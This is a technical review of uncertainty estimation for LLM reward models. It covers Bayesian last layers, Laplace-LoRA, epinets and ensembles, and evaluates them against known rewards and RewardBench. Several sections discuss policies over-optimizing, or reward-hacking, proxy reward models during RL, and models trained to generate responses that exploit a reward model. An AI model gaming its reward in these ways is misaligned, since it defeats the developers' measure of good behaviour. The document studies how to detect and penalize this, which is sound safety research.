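Both uncertainties were 1 before any data. After n comparisons along a feature, its uncertainty is 1/√(n + 1), so it keeps shrinking as data accumulate. Dropout at a fixed rate does not guarantee this. Restoring the comparison weights, with every prediction at 50%, changes the diagonal entries to 26 and 1.25 and raises the uncertainties to 0.20 and 0.89.

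H also accounts for features that always change together. Suppose feature 1 is length, feature 2 is detail, and in all 100 comparisons one response was both longer and more detailed, by 1 on each. H then has 101 in its diagonal entries and 100 in its off-diagonal entries. The uncertainty is 0.10 for (1, 1), a response that is longer and more detailed. For (1, −1), a response that is longer but less detailed, it is 1.41, the same as before any data, because the comparisons give information about the combined effect of length and detail but not about how much each contributes.

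### One response or a pair

In the earlier example, H has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. Responses A and B to the same prompt have embeddings (2, 3) and (1, 3).

| | Embedding | Variance | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | (2, 3) | 4/101 + 9/2 = 4.54 | 2.13 |
| Score of B | (1, 3) | 1/101 + 9/2 = 4.51 | 2.12 |
| A − B | (1, 0) | 1/101 = 0.01 | 0.10 |

Both scores are very uncertain because only one comparison bears on feature 2. But feature 2 adds the same amount to both scores, whatever its weight. Only feature 1 differs between A and B, and the data cover it well.

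Using the separate uncertainties of the two scores can therefore make a well-supported preference look uncertain. *RewardUQ* bounds the preference probability by pairing the highest plausible score of one response with the lowest plausible score of the other. If the trained weight on feature 1 is 1, A leads by 1.0 and the predicted probability is 73%. With score intervals of one u on each side, the bounds run from 4% to 99%, whereas using the uncertainty of the difference gives 71% to 75%. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident only when the two score intervals don't overlap, so it would class this one as unconfident. The bounds are conservative because u(A − B) cannot exceed u(A) + u(B), but they can be very loose.

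Features that depend only on the prompt are the extreme case, because they cancel out of every comparison. H gains no curvature along them, so a prompt feature with a value of 3 adds 9/λ to the variance of the score of every response to that prompt, however many comparisons are collected.

The shared part matters for penalties too. The variances of A and B differ by 0.03, just as they would without feature 2, so a penalty on variance separates the two responses as intended. Their standard deviations differ by only 0.007, compared with 0.10 without feature 2, so a penalty on standard deviation barely separates them. (This clean split requires that H has no off-diagonal entries linking the shared features to the others.)

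Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a similar formula with a different matrix. They add up the outer products of the individual embeddings, both preferred and rejected, instead of the differences:

M = λI + Σ z zᵀ

u(x, y) = b √(zᵀ M⁻¹ z)

If the network is infinitely wide, the error of the score is provably at most b times the uncertainty u, plus a constant, with high probability. The factor b depends on the dataset and on the probability required.

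M depends on which kinds of response appeared in training, while H depends on which differences between responses the raters judged. Suppose the training data has 101 comparisons, all 202 responses open with a greeting, and one feature is 1 for responses that do. With b = 1, the diagonal entry for this feature is 203 in M, so the feature adds an uncertainty of only 0.07. The same entry in H is still 1, so the feature adds 1.0. H gives the better uncertainty estimate for a new pair in which only one response has a greeting, because no rater has compared a response that has a greeting with one that lacks it.

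Zhang and colleagues reintroduce differences when they train the language model, by subtracting the reward of a set of reference responses. They look for the plausible head weights that are worst for the whole batch. The penalty depends on the gap between the average embedding of the new responses and that of the reference responses, so whatever the two sets share cancels. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses differences from the start, both in the matrix and in the bound on how far a preference probability could move.

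### Laplace over LoRA adapters

A Bayesian last layer treats the backbone's weights as known exactly. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) extended the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters throughout the network. This method, Laplace-LoRA, leaves fine-tuning unchanged and estimates uncertainty afterwards.

H is too large to store in full. Rank-8 adapters on Llama 2 7B have about 6 million trainable numbers, so H would have about 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues ignore the entries of H that link different layers. They approximate each layer's block by multiplying entries of two smaller matrices, one summarizing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For an adapter matrix with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the full block would have over a billion entries, while the two factors have 16.8 million and 64. The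 larger factor is still the size of the original weight matrix, which would cancel LoRA's memory savings, so they store a low-rank version of it. They also compute curvature from the Fisher information, which uses only first derivatives, because a true Hessian can produce negative variances in a deep network.

The score is no longer linear in the uncertain weights, now called θ. Yang and colleagues therefore replace it with its tangent at the trained values θ̂:

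r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ̂(x, y) + J · (θ − θ̂)

u(x, y) = √(Jᵀ H⁻¹ J)

The gradient J lists how much the score changes per unit change in each adapter weight. The formula is the earlier one with J in place of z, because the gradient for a linear head is the embedding z itself.

In a toy adapter with one number in each matrix, the score is a × b, with trained values a = 0.5 and b = 2. The score is then 1 and its gradient is (2, 0.5). If a and b are independent and each has a variance of 0.01, u is √(0.01 × (4 + 0.25)) = 0.21. Raising both numbers by 0.1 gives a true score of 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.26, while the tangent approximation gives 1.25. The gap widens for larger changes.

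A developer could instead draw weights from the Gaussian and run the full network with each draw, but Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which the linearized version predicted better. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian adapters, also describes Laplace-LoRA in linearized form. The main drawback of linearization is that each new response needs a backward pass through the model to compute J, as *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

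The prior strength λ sets the uncertainty where data are missing. Yang and colleagues choose λ by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over weights drawn from the prior. This requires no validation set, which helps when labels are scarce.

The same group applied the method to reward models in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024). They subtracted a multiple of each score's standard deviation or variance from the score, which improved best-of-n sampling. They estimated uncertainty for each response separately, so their estimates include any uncertainty that responses to the same prompt share.

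Another option is to let all layers vary but only along a limited set of directions, which falls between modelling uncertainty in one layer and in every adapter. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train a small reward model briefly, record its weights at each step and find the main directions in which the weights moved. They then keep a Gaussian distribution over positions along 200 of these directions and use an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy readings, to update it after each new comparison. They tested the method on simulated robots and mazes, and leave open whether it would work for reward models the size of a language model.

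### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network has an extra input, the epistemic index s, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) introduced the term. In a reward model, the score for response y to prompt x becomes r(x, y | s). With s fixed, the network is an ordinary reward model that scores every response with the same function. A different s gives a different reward function, which should fit the training data about as well but may score unfamiliar responses differently. The spread of a response's scores over many draws of s measures the epistemic uncertainty.

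An ensemble of K members is a special case in which s is a whole number from 1 to K that selects a member. In Monte Carlo dropout, s is the dropout mask. In a Laplace approximation, s is a list of Gaussian random numbers that determines how far to move the weights from their trained values. The definition covers both good and bad methods, so the quality of the uncertainty depends on how the network uses s and on its training.

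Language reward models have so far used fairly simple epistemic neural networks. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used ten heads on a frozen backbone and pulled each towards its random starting weights, which makes the network an anchored ensemble. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) built a larger network on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its index runs from 0 to 100. Index 0 selects a single ordinary head that supplies the reward for training. Each other value selects a pair of small networks whose outputs are added. One, the prior network, has fixed random weights, and the other, the differential network, learns from the comparisons.

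The fixed prior networks create the disagreement, and training removes it where there are data. Suppose the prior networks for two values of s put the margin between two responses at +0.8 and −0.6. If many comparisons show that the margin should be 1.0, the differential networks learn to output 0.2 and 1.6, so both totals are 1.0. For an unfamiliar pair with the same prior margins, the differential networks have not been trained to correct the prior. If they output about 0.1 each, the totals are about 0.9 and −0.5, and the two reward functions rank the responses in opposite order.

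*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) notes that the training loss reduces uncertainty only near the training data. The developer therefore has to choose the size of the initial disagreement, which plays the same role as λ in a Laplace approximation. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried three output scales for their heads, the largest 100 times the smallest.

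A separate network for every value of s becomes expensive as the number of values grows. Osband and colleagues proposed the epinet, one small network that takes s as a list of Gaussian random numbers along with features from the base model:

score = base(x, y) + learned(features, s) + prior(features, s)

The large base model runs once per response, and only the two small parts run again for each list s. During training, the developer blocks gradients from the epinet into the base model, so learning to estimate uncertainty does not change the base model's features. In a simplified case with a linear model, numerical targets and added noise, the epinet's predictions provably approach the exact Bayesian answer as s gets longer. The proof does not cover preference labels. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, added an epinet to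 the language model BERT to choose which classification examples to label.

To measure the uncertainty of a pair, Asghari and colleagues compute the probability that a rater would choose one response over the other for each of the 100 sampled values of s, using the same s for both responses. They then take the variance of these probabilities, which is unaffected by anything that raises both scores equally.

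### Predicting several answers at once

A joint prediction gives the probability of a combination of outcomes. An ordinary network can only multiply its separate predictions, as if the outcomes were independent. An epistemic network multiplies the outcomes' probabilities separately for each value of s, then averages the products over the values of s.

For the wedding toasts, every ensemble member predicted a 50% chance that a rater would choose A. For the question on inheritance law, half predicted 90% and half 10%, which also averages 50%. The probability that two raters will both choose A is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the toasts, but for the legal question it is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.41. In the legal case, the first rater's choice helps predict the second's because it is evidence about which half of the ensemble is right.

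The difference grows with the number of predictions. Suppose ten legal comparisons all depend on the same rule, A is the better answer in each, and the raters choose it every time. A single model that predicts 50% for each comparison gives this outcome a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The ensemble gives it 17%. Yet scoring the ten predictions one at a time gives the two models identical losses.

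Experiments also show this pattern. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark with artificial data, found clear differences between methods on ten simultaneous predictions, but not on single predictions. Dwaracherla and colleagues found the same with reward models. Their ten-head network and a single head had similar losses on single comparisons, but the ten-head network did much better on joint predictions. Osband and colleagues prove that a network that predicts single outcomes almost perfectly can still support decisions no better than random guesses in some problems, whereas good joint predictions always support near-optimal decisions.

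For reward models, joint predictions matter most when a developer uses many scores together. If fifty uncertain comparisons all depend on one legal rule, labelling the first few may settle the rest, but the developer can't tell that from a list of fifty separate uncertainties. The contrast between u(A) and u(A − B) shows the same problem with just two scores. Under the H from the worked example, the errors in the scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.999, which is lost if u(A) and u(B) are reported separately.

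Calibration error and other measures that score each prediction separately cannot detect such a loss. Zhou and Biyik used measures of this kind to evaluate Laplace approximations, last-layer sampling, dropout, ensembles and their own method, and they list joint predictions as a topic for future work.

### Does uncertainty grow with distance from the data?

The table compares the methods on the two-feature example by giving the uncertainty of a response a distance t out along each feature. The calculations assume a quadratic loss with the same H, anchors with a variance of 1, and trained weights of 1.0 and 0.3.

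| Linear head with | Feature 1 (100 comparisons) | Feature 2 (1 comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 0.10t | 0.71t |
| Ensemble, different seeds only | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble, anchors or fixed priors | 0.01t | 0.50t |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.1 | 0.33t | 0.10t |

The uncertainty of the Laplace approximation and the anchored ensemble grows with distance, and much faster along the feature with little data. Anchors and fixed prior networks share a row because, for a linear head, penalizing the size of the learned part is the same as pulling the total towards the prior. Their values are too small because the heads all train on the same labels. Dropout's uncertainty also grows with distance, but it wrongly grows faster along the feature with more data, because it depends on the size of the trained weights and that feature happens to have the larger weight.

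Growing uncertainty doesn't necessarily protect against extreme responses. If feature 1 is length, the head predicts a reward of 50 for a response at t = 50, with an uncertainty of 5. Subtracting twice the uncertainty leaves 40, so the longest response still scores highest, even if raters would start to dislike extra length at t = 5. The Laplace formula accounts for uncertainty about the slope of the line but assumes that the relationship is linear. Heads with hidden layers can fit curves, but how widely their scores spread far from the data depends on their design and on the scale of the prior.

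These methods all measure distances between embeddings, or between gradients in the case of Laplace-LoRA. As with shared-backbone ensembles, an error in a response that barely changes the backbone's features therefore barely raises u, no matter how many comparisons the developer has collected. Laplace-LoRA allows for changes in the backbone's weights, but it computes gradients from the trained network's internal features, so two responses with nearly the same features at every layer will also have nearly the same uncertainty.

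Zhang and colleagues defend the last-layer approach by arguing that pretraining on vast amounts of text gives the backbone general features, while the head learns only from the preference data and so is more likely to be the source of error. They cite experiments in which retraining only the final layer on better data stopped a network from relying on misleading cues. But *RewardUQ* found that methods with a frozen backbone depend heavily on which model supplies the embeddings, which suggests that general features often lack information a reward model needs.

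Osband and colleagues partly avoided this limit in their ImageNet experiments by giving some of their fixed prior networks the raw image instead of the base model's features. Two images could then receive different uncertainties even when their features matched. The language reward models from Dwaracherla and colleagues and from Asghari and colleagues can't do this because their heads take only the embedding. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as one of the next steps.

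## Does the uncertainty predict error when the true reward is known?

Uncertainty estimates are weak at ranking a reward model's errors on ordinary responses, but better at spotting responses unlike its training data. The evidence comes mainly from three studies that used different methods on different material. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) compared a Bayesian last layer, an ensemble and dropout on Atari games whose true score is known. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested ensembles on text summaries. Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed the last-layer formula with the matrix M and compared it with ensembles.

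### Ensembles on text summaries

Gleave and Irving used a dataset of human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with 92,858 comparisons for training and 50,719 for testing. They trained a gold reward model, which they call an oracle, on all the human feedback. They then took a subset of the comparisons, replaced the human labels with labels drawn from the gold model's predicted probabilities, and trained ensembles on the relabeled comparisons. The gold model's probabilities are therefore the true probabilities of the new labels.

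Each ensemble member was a complete reward model with 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own random head and its own version of the data. For each member, every comparison counted either twice or not at all, with equal probability, so each member trained on about half of the subset.

The uncertainty of a pair was the variance, across ensemble members, of the predicted probability that a rater would choose the first summary. The error was the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the gold model's, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the gold model gives 70% and the ensemble 60%, the error is about 0.02. If the ensemble gives 40%, it is about 0.2. If both give 50%, the error is zero even though the rater's choice is unpredictable, because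 aleatoric uncertainty doesn't count as error.

The rank correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.25 with 3 ensemble members to 0.36 with 42, the highest in any experiment. The correlation also rose modestly with model size. Resampling the data for each member made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving square 0.36 and conclude that the uncertainty explains at most 13% of the variation in error. The predicted probabilities, however, were well calibrated.

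### How high could the correlation have been?

A correlation of 0.36 is better than it sounds, because even perfect uncertainty estimates would not reach 1. They give only the likely size of an error, and the actual error may be much smaller or larger.

Suppose the errors on each half of the pairs follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on one half and 2 on the other, and a method identifies exactly which pairs are in which half. A pair from the uncertain half then has a larger error than a pair from the other half only 70% of the time. The rank correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error is 0.35, about what Gleave and Irving found. The correlation rises to 0.51 if the larger standard deviation is 3, and to 0.76 if it is 10.

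So a correlation of 0.36 could come from poor estimates, or from good estimates on pairs that should hardly differ in uncertainty. Gleave and Irving do not calculate the highest correlation that good estimates could reach on their data. Their comparisons are all between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, so it is plausible that the pairs differ little in uncertainty.

They extrapolate from the rise between 3 and 42 members to suggest that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. This looks doubtful, because 42 members already remove most of the noise that a larger ensemble could remove. If predictions are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from 3 members is typically off by about half, but one estimated from 42 is off by only about 11%. The remaining shortfall probably comes from errors that the members share or from a low upper limit on how well uncertainty can predict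 error, and training more members in the same way would fix neither.

### Choosing which summaries to label

Gleave and Irving ran the direct test to explain earlier disappointing results with active learning, in which the model chooses its own training examples. They repeatedly drew 16 human comparisons at random and gave a 417-million-parameter model the label of the one that looked most informative, up to 4,096 labels. They tried three ways of choosing. One took the pair with a prediction closest to 50%, another took the pair with the largest variance between ensemble members, and the third, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and took the pair to which that member gave the highest reward. Over five training runs, none significantly beat random choice on either Reddit posts or news articles.

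The paper has a convincing explanation for the rule based on predictions near 50%. The rule favours pairs with noisy labels, because in this dataset the aleatoric uncertainty varied a lot between pairs and was often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty.

Gleave and Irving mostly blame the weak correlation between uncertainty and error for the variance rule's failure, but it can't easily explain why the rule gave no benefit at all. If uncertainty and error both followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.36, the most uncertain of 16 pairs would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the rule should have found harder pairs than random choice did. The correlation may have been lower early in training, when the model had seen few labels, or labels on the harder pairs may have taught the model little because they were noisy or redundant. Gleave and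 Irving also point out that a fixed pool limits what any rule can gain, and that newly generated pairs of summaries might be more informative. In later work on reward models that score single steps of reasoning, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty complement each other.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's uncertainty was poor because all its members came from one pretrained model. In their account, a reward model that stays close to its pretrained starting point can learn from few comparisons, but an ensemble of such models has little diversity. They did not test this explanation by pretraining several models, but Eisenstein and colleagues later found that ensembles are more robust when their members have different pretraining seeds, which fits it.

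### Last-layer uncertainty during reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues studied responses that a language model produces while exploiting a reward model's mistakes. They used two datasets, the Reddit summaries and a set of dialogues about helpful and harmless behaviour. For each, they trained a gold model with 13 billion parameters, drew preference labels from its predicted probabilities and mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random. They then trained a proxy reward model with 7 billion parameters on these labels.

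Next, they trained a language model against the proxy for 1,500 steps. They removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, to provoke the worst over-optimization they could. Every 10 steps they saved responses and recorded the gold reward, the proxy reward and each method's uncertainty. The last-layer formula needed only the proxy's own embeddings. They compared it mainly with an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, roughly equal in total size to the proxy. They also ran an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, which needs far more compute.

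The last-layer uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward on both datasets. The uncertainty of the 3-billion-parameter ensemble followed the gap less closely, and on the summaries it did not rise steadily. Adding two more members did not help. Zhang and colleagues think the smaller models had not learned the preferences well enough. They plot these relationships but give no correlation coefficients, so we cannot compare them with the 0.36 from Gleave and Irving. They include the 7-billion-parameter ensemble for completeness and do not claim that their method beats it. The result therefore supports using one larger model with last-layer uncertainty over several smaller ones, but is weak evidence about which method is better when the underlying models are equally good.

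The plots may also make every method look better than it is, because they pool responses from the whole training run. Suppose the average gap is 0.2 and the average uncertainty is 1.0 at step 100, and they rise to 2.0 and 1.5 by step 1,000. The plots would show uncertainty rising with the gap even if the more uncertain responses at any one step had no larger gaps than the others. A developer could use such an uncertainty to decide when to stop training, but not which responses to distrust.

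Another weakness of the gap as a measure of error is that it can include the arbitrary constant that a Bradley-Terry reward may add for each prompt. Gleave and Irving avoid this by comparing probabilities. If the gap is always that of the 7-billion-parameter proxy, as the description suggests, the smaller ensemble also had to predict the mistakes of a model outside the ensemble.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process on the same embeddings. Its uncertainty depends on how similar a new response is to individual training examples (here, 2,000 of them). It did about as well as the last-layer formula on the dialogues. On the summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. So even with identical embeddings, how a method measures distance from the data can determine whether it raises a false alarm.

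A second experiment used reward models trained on human preferences and applied each method's uncertainty as a penalty during reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses in both orders, and three people voted whenever its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives wins and losses and omits ties.

| Comparison | Summaries (100 prompts) | Dialogues (200 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
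| Last-layer penalty against small-ensemble penalty | 64–26 | 79–62 |
| AdvPO against last-layer penalty | 67–30 | 72–49 |
| AdvPO against no penalty | 75–18 | 62–40 |
| AdvPO against no penalty, with reference responses | 55–39 | 71–50 |

AdvPO is Zhang and colleagues' name for their own training method, which penalizes a whole batch at once and uses reference responses.

The last-layer penalty clearly beat the ensemble penalty on summaries, but its margin on dialogues could easily be due to chance. Even the win on summaries may not be due to better uncertainty estimates. Zhang and colleagues' formula for ensemble penalties starts from the members' average score, so the ensemble run probably had a weaker reward even before the penalty, because it averaged three small models instead of using one larger one.

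The second row compares two uses of the same uncertainty estimate, and their results differ by about as much as those of the different estimates in the first row. The last row is the best control for AdvPO, because both methods have the reference responses and only AdvPO uses uncertainty. On summaries, AdvPO's lead over ordinary training shrinks from 57 wins to 16 when ordinary training also gets the references. Much of AdvPO's advantage there seems to come from the references, which were high quality in that dataset.

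### Atari games with a known score

Brown and colleagues could compare their reward models with an exact ground truth, the game score. For each of five Atari games, they ranked 12 recorded demonstrations by score, hid the on-screen score, and trained reward models on the resulting comparisons.

Their Bayesian last layer uses a network that turns each moment of play into 64 features. They froze this network and sampled 200,000 sets of head weights from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits sets of weights in proportion to how plausible they are. Unlike the Laplace approximation, this method doesn't assume that the posterior is bell-shaped. The ensemble had five complete networks, each trained with a different seed and different clips from the demonstrations. The dropout model applied 50 random masks to its last layer, at a dropout rate of 0.5.

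They then used each method to evaluate several players, including four programs of mostly increasing skill, A to D, and one that never presses a button. The idle player scores zero in every game, but in three of them it can survive for a very long time, so a reward model that has learned to give a small reward for each moment of play will rate it far too highly. For each player, Brown and colleagues calculated the average predicted reward and a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of the predictions. If the uncertainty is useful, the cautious estimate should rank the idle player last even in games where the average does not.

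The table gives the idle player's rank among the five, calculated from their figures. The number before the arrow is based on the average, and the number after it is based on the cautious estimate. The correct rank is always 5.

| Game | Bayesian last layer | Ensemble of five | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 1 → 5 |
| Breakout | 1 → 4 | 5 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Enduro | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
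| Seaquest | 1 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Space Invaders | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |

The Bayesian last layer's average was wrong in three games. Its uncertainty corrected one of these errors fully and another almost fully. Dropout's average was wrong in four games, and its uncertainty corrected one.

The ensemble looks best, but its average prediction already ranked the idle player last in every game, so its uncertainty had nothing to correct. It did badly on the other four players. Its cautious estimates reversed the order of A to D in Breakout and put D, the best, below the other three in Beam Rider. In Breakout it also predicted much less reward for two programs that score around 400 than for A, which scores about 2. The ensemble's members may simply have learned that long games are bad, which would also explain why they correctly ranked the idle player last.

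The Bayesian last layer ranked A to D correctly in four of the five games, and in Seaquest it swapped only C and D, whose scores are nearly equal. Dropout ranked them correctly in all five. But better players mostly survive longer, as Brown and colleagues noticed, so a reward model that measured little more than survival time would also rank A to D well. Such a model would rank the idle player first in the games where that player survives longest.

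In Seaquest, the Bayesian last layer was confidently wrong about the idle player. Its cautious estimate was 842.5 for that player and at most 25.4 for any other. The cause may be that the linear head handles extreme values poorly, in this case an extreme game length. When Brown and colleagues added a single ranked demonstration of idle play, the idle player's estimate fell to −578.2.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty method. The Bayesian model's features came from extra training tasks that the dropout model did not have, such as predicting which button the player pressed. In Breakout, the idle player's game lasted 7,000 steps in the Bayesian test and 99,994 in the other two tests, which made the Bayesian model's test easier.

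A reward model can also be highly uncertain about a good player. One program scored 401 in Breakout, while the best demonstration scored 32. The Bayesian last layer gave the program a cautious estimate of −370.2, far below the idle player's, so a developer who penalized uncertainty would have rejected the best player in the test. The low estimate was reasonable, because no demonstration had shown whether such play was good.

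### Familiar and unfamiliar responses

The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested the uncertainty on different tasks. Gleave and Irving tested whether it could rank errors among similar pairs of summaries, and it did so poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it gave a warning as a language model moved away from the training data over hundreds of steps. Brown and colleagues included a player unlike any of the demonstrations. The uncertainty worked better in these last two cases, though not reliably.

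A later test with larger models found a similar contrast within one experiment. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label comparisons and trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on them with different seeds. On ordinary responses, the disagreement between the two reward models correlated at −0.05 with the gold score. On unusual responses from a model trained to generate them, the correlation was −0.70.

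This only partly repeats Gleave and Irving's experiment. Bukharin and colleagues compared disagreement with response quality, not with the reward model's error, and a reward model can be quite accurate about a bad response. Their estimate of disagreement is also very noisy because it comes from only two ensemble members.

The −0.70 correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. The generating model was meant to find responses that the first reward model scored well and the second scored very badly. The first model's scores were similar for ordinary and unusual responses. If they also varied little among the unusual ones, the disagreement was large mainly where the second model's score was low. The correlation would mostly reflect that the second model and the gold model agree about which responses are bad. The −0.05 correlation does not have this problem, and it is a reason not to penalize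 disagreement among ordinary responses, as Bukharin and colleagues also conclude.

The studies conflict on which method is best. The last-layer formula beat the small ensemble in Zhang and colleagues' plots, whereas the ensemble was the only method to detect the idle player in every game. Both results are weak evidence for ranking the methods because the underlying models differed in size or training. *RewardUQ* later compared more methods under common conditions, but against curated labels instead of a known reward.

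### Small models, a single task or the wrong truth?

A plausible reason for Gleave and Irving's weak correlations is that their models were small. Their reward models agreed with human raters on only 61% to 65% of test pairs, and the correlation improved somewhat with model size. Newer evidence from ordinary language models points in the same direction. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) split the reducible error in next-token prediction into two parts. The visible part equals the disagreement between ensemble members, and averaging their predictions removes it. The invisible part remains after averaging because the members share it.

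Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the error. This held in all six series of models they fitted, although the size of the trend depends on an uncertain estimate of how much error is irreducible. They also measured error as the KL divergence from a larger reference model, much as Gleave and Irving did. For the larger models, disagreement predicted this error better than the spread of a single model's predictions did.

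Reward models may benefit less because their ensembles usually start from one pretrained model, while most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied had members with separate pretraining. They estimate that members sharing the first 90% of their training lose about 82% of the disagreement that fully separate members would have. The near-zero correlation that Bukharin and colleagues found with 8-billion-parameter models also suggests that model size alone is not enough.

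The choice of task probably matters too. Gleave and Irving warn that summarization is narrow and may be an unusually hard case. Zhang and colleagues' small ensemble failed on the same Reddit summaries but did better on dialogues, which supports this, though two datasets and one ensemble are weak evidence.

The gold model is a less likely cause of the low correlation. Gleave and Irving do not state its size, but it was trained on the same task with the same human data, and it may have been built much like the ensemble members. If so, mistakes it shares with them would not count as errors. The remaining errors would come largely from limited data and random variation in training, which disagreement should detect best, so the resemblance would tend to raise the correlation. The correlation could well be lower than 0.36 if it were measured against the true preferences of human readers.

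A reference model that did not supply the training labels can lower the measured correlation between uncertainty and error. Suppose that two reward models both give a response its true value of 1.0, but the reference wrongly gives it 0.2. Both appear to have an error of 0.8, although they agree exactly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns of a similar problem in its own experiment, which used a stronger reward model as the reference for two weaker ones. The measured errors of the two weaker models had a correlation of about 0.65, but some of that may come from the stronger model's own mistakes. Gleave and Irving avoided this problem because they trained their ensembles on the gold model's labels, so its predictions were the true values in their experiment.

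## Which method does best on curated and expert-labelled preference pairs?

No method is consistently best. *RewardUQ*, the broadest direct comparison, trained four kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model under one procedure and tested them on pairs with curated labels. A Bayesian linear head led most often, but the starting model mattered more than the uncertainty method. The ranking depends on each model's accuracy, the width of its intervals, and whether its uncertainty is higher where it errs.

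### Where the curated labels come from

The test pairs come from *RewardBench*, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled because older test sets of human preferences were too noisy. Annotators disagree so often on those sets that reward models reach at most 60% to 70% accuracy. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs in which one response is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. The 2,985 pairs fall into four categories.

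| Category | Pairs | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | In 290 pairs, the preferred response comes from a stronger model. In 68, it has a much higher score from GPT-4. |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 419 pairs come from LLMBar, a hand-checked set made up mostly of trick questions. In 37, the GPT-4 scores are close. |
| Safety | 740 | In 490 pairs, the right response is to refuse. In 250, the request only sounds dangerous and the right response is to answer. |
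| Reasoning | 1,431 | 984 pairs set working code against buggy code. 447 set a reference solution to a mathematics problem against a wrong one. |

People at RewardBench or at the projects that supplied the pairs checked the labels by hand. RewardBench instructed its reviewers to prefer a smaller dataset to a contradictory one, and they discarded about a tenth of the responses with GPT-4 scores.

These labels are more reliable than an ordinary rater's, but only the Reasoning category has something like an answer key. Even there, a reward model could get the mathematics pairs right just by favouring human-sounding text, because humans wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

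### Four methods under one procedure

*RewardUQ* compares these methods:

- 20 small heads on a frozen backbone
- 8 LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 masks, on a policy trained by DPO
- a Bayesian linear head on a frozen backbone, with the unweighted Laplace formula

The starting models come from two families, Qwen3 and Skywork-Reward-V2. The Qwen3 models used here are general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that the company Skywork had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

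The researchers chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons labelled by AI. For each starting model, they discarded settings with poor calibration on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and kept the one with the highest ranking score. They then also trained on Skywork's public dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and on a mixture of about 273,000 made for the Tulu 3 language model. The final test was always RewardBench, where they averaged the results within each category and then across the four categories, so a Chat pair counts about four times as much as a typical Reasoning pair.

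### The ranking score

In *RewardUQ*, a response with reward r and uncertainty u has an interval of plausible scores from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a multiplier, and a prediction is confident when the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The confident-true rate, CT, is the share of all pairs on which the model is both confident and right. The confident-false rate, CF, is the share on which it is confident and wrong. If a is the accuracy, the ranking score is

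score = CT / (a + α(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + αa)

The constant α determines how much accuracy affects the score. At α = 0, the score is the proportion of right predictions that are confident minus the proportion of wrong predictions that are confident, so accuracy has no effect of its own. At α = 1, the score is CT − CF. *RewardUQ* sets α to 0.2 as a compromise.

At 80% accuracy and α = 0.2, the denominators are 0.84 and 0.36. A model that is confident and right on 60 pairs out of 100, and confident and wrong on 5, scores 0.60/0.84 − 0.05/0.36, or 0.58. The table compares this model with three others.

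| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
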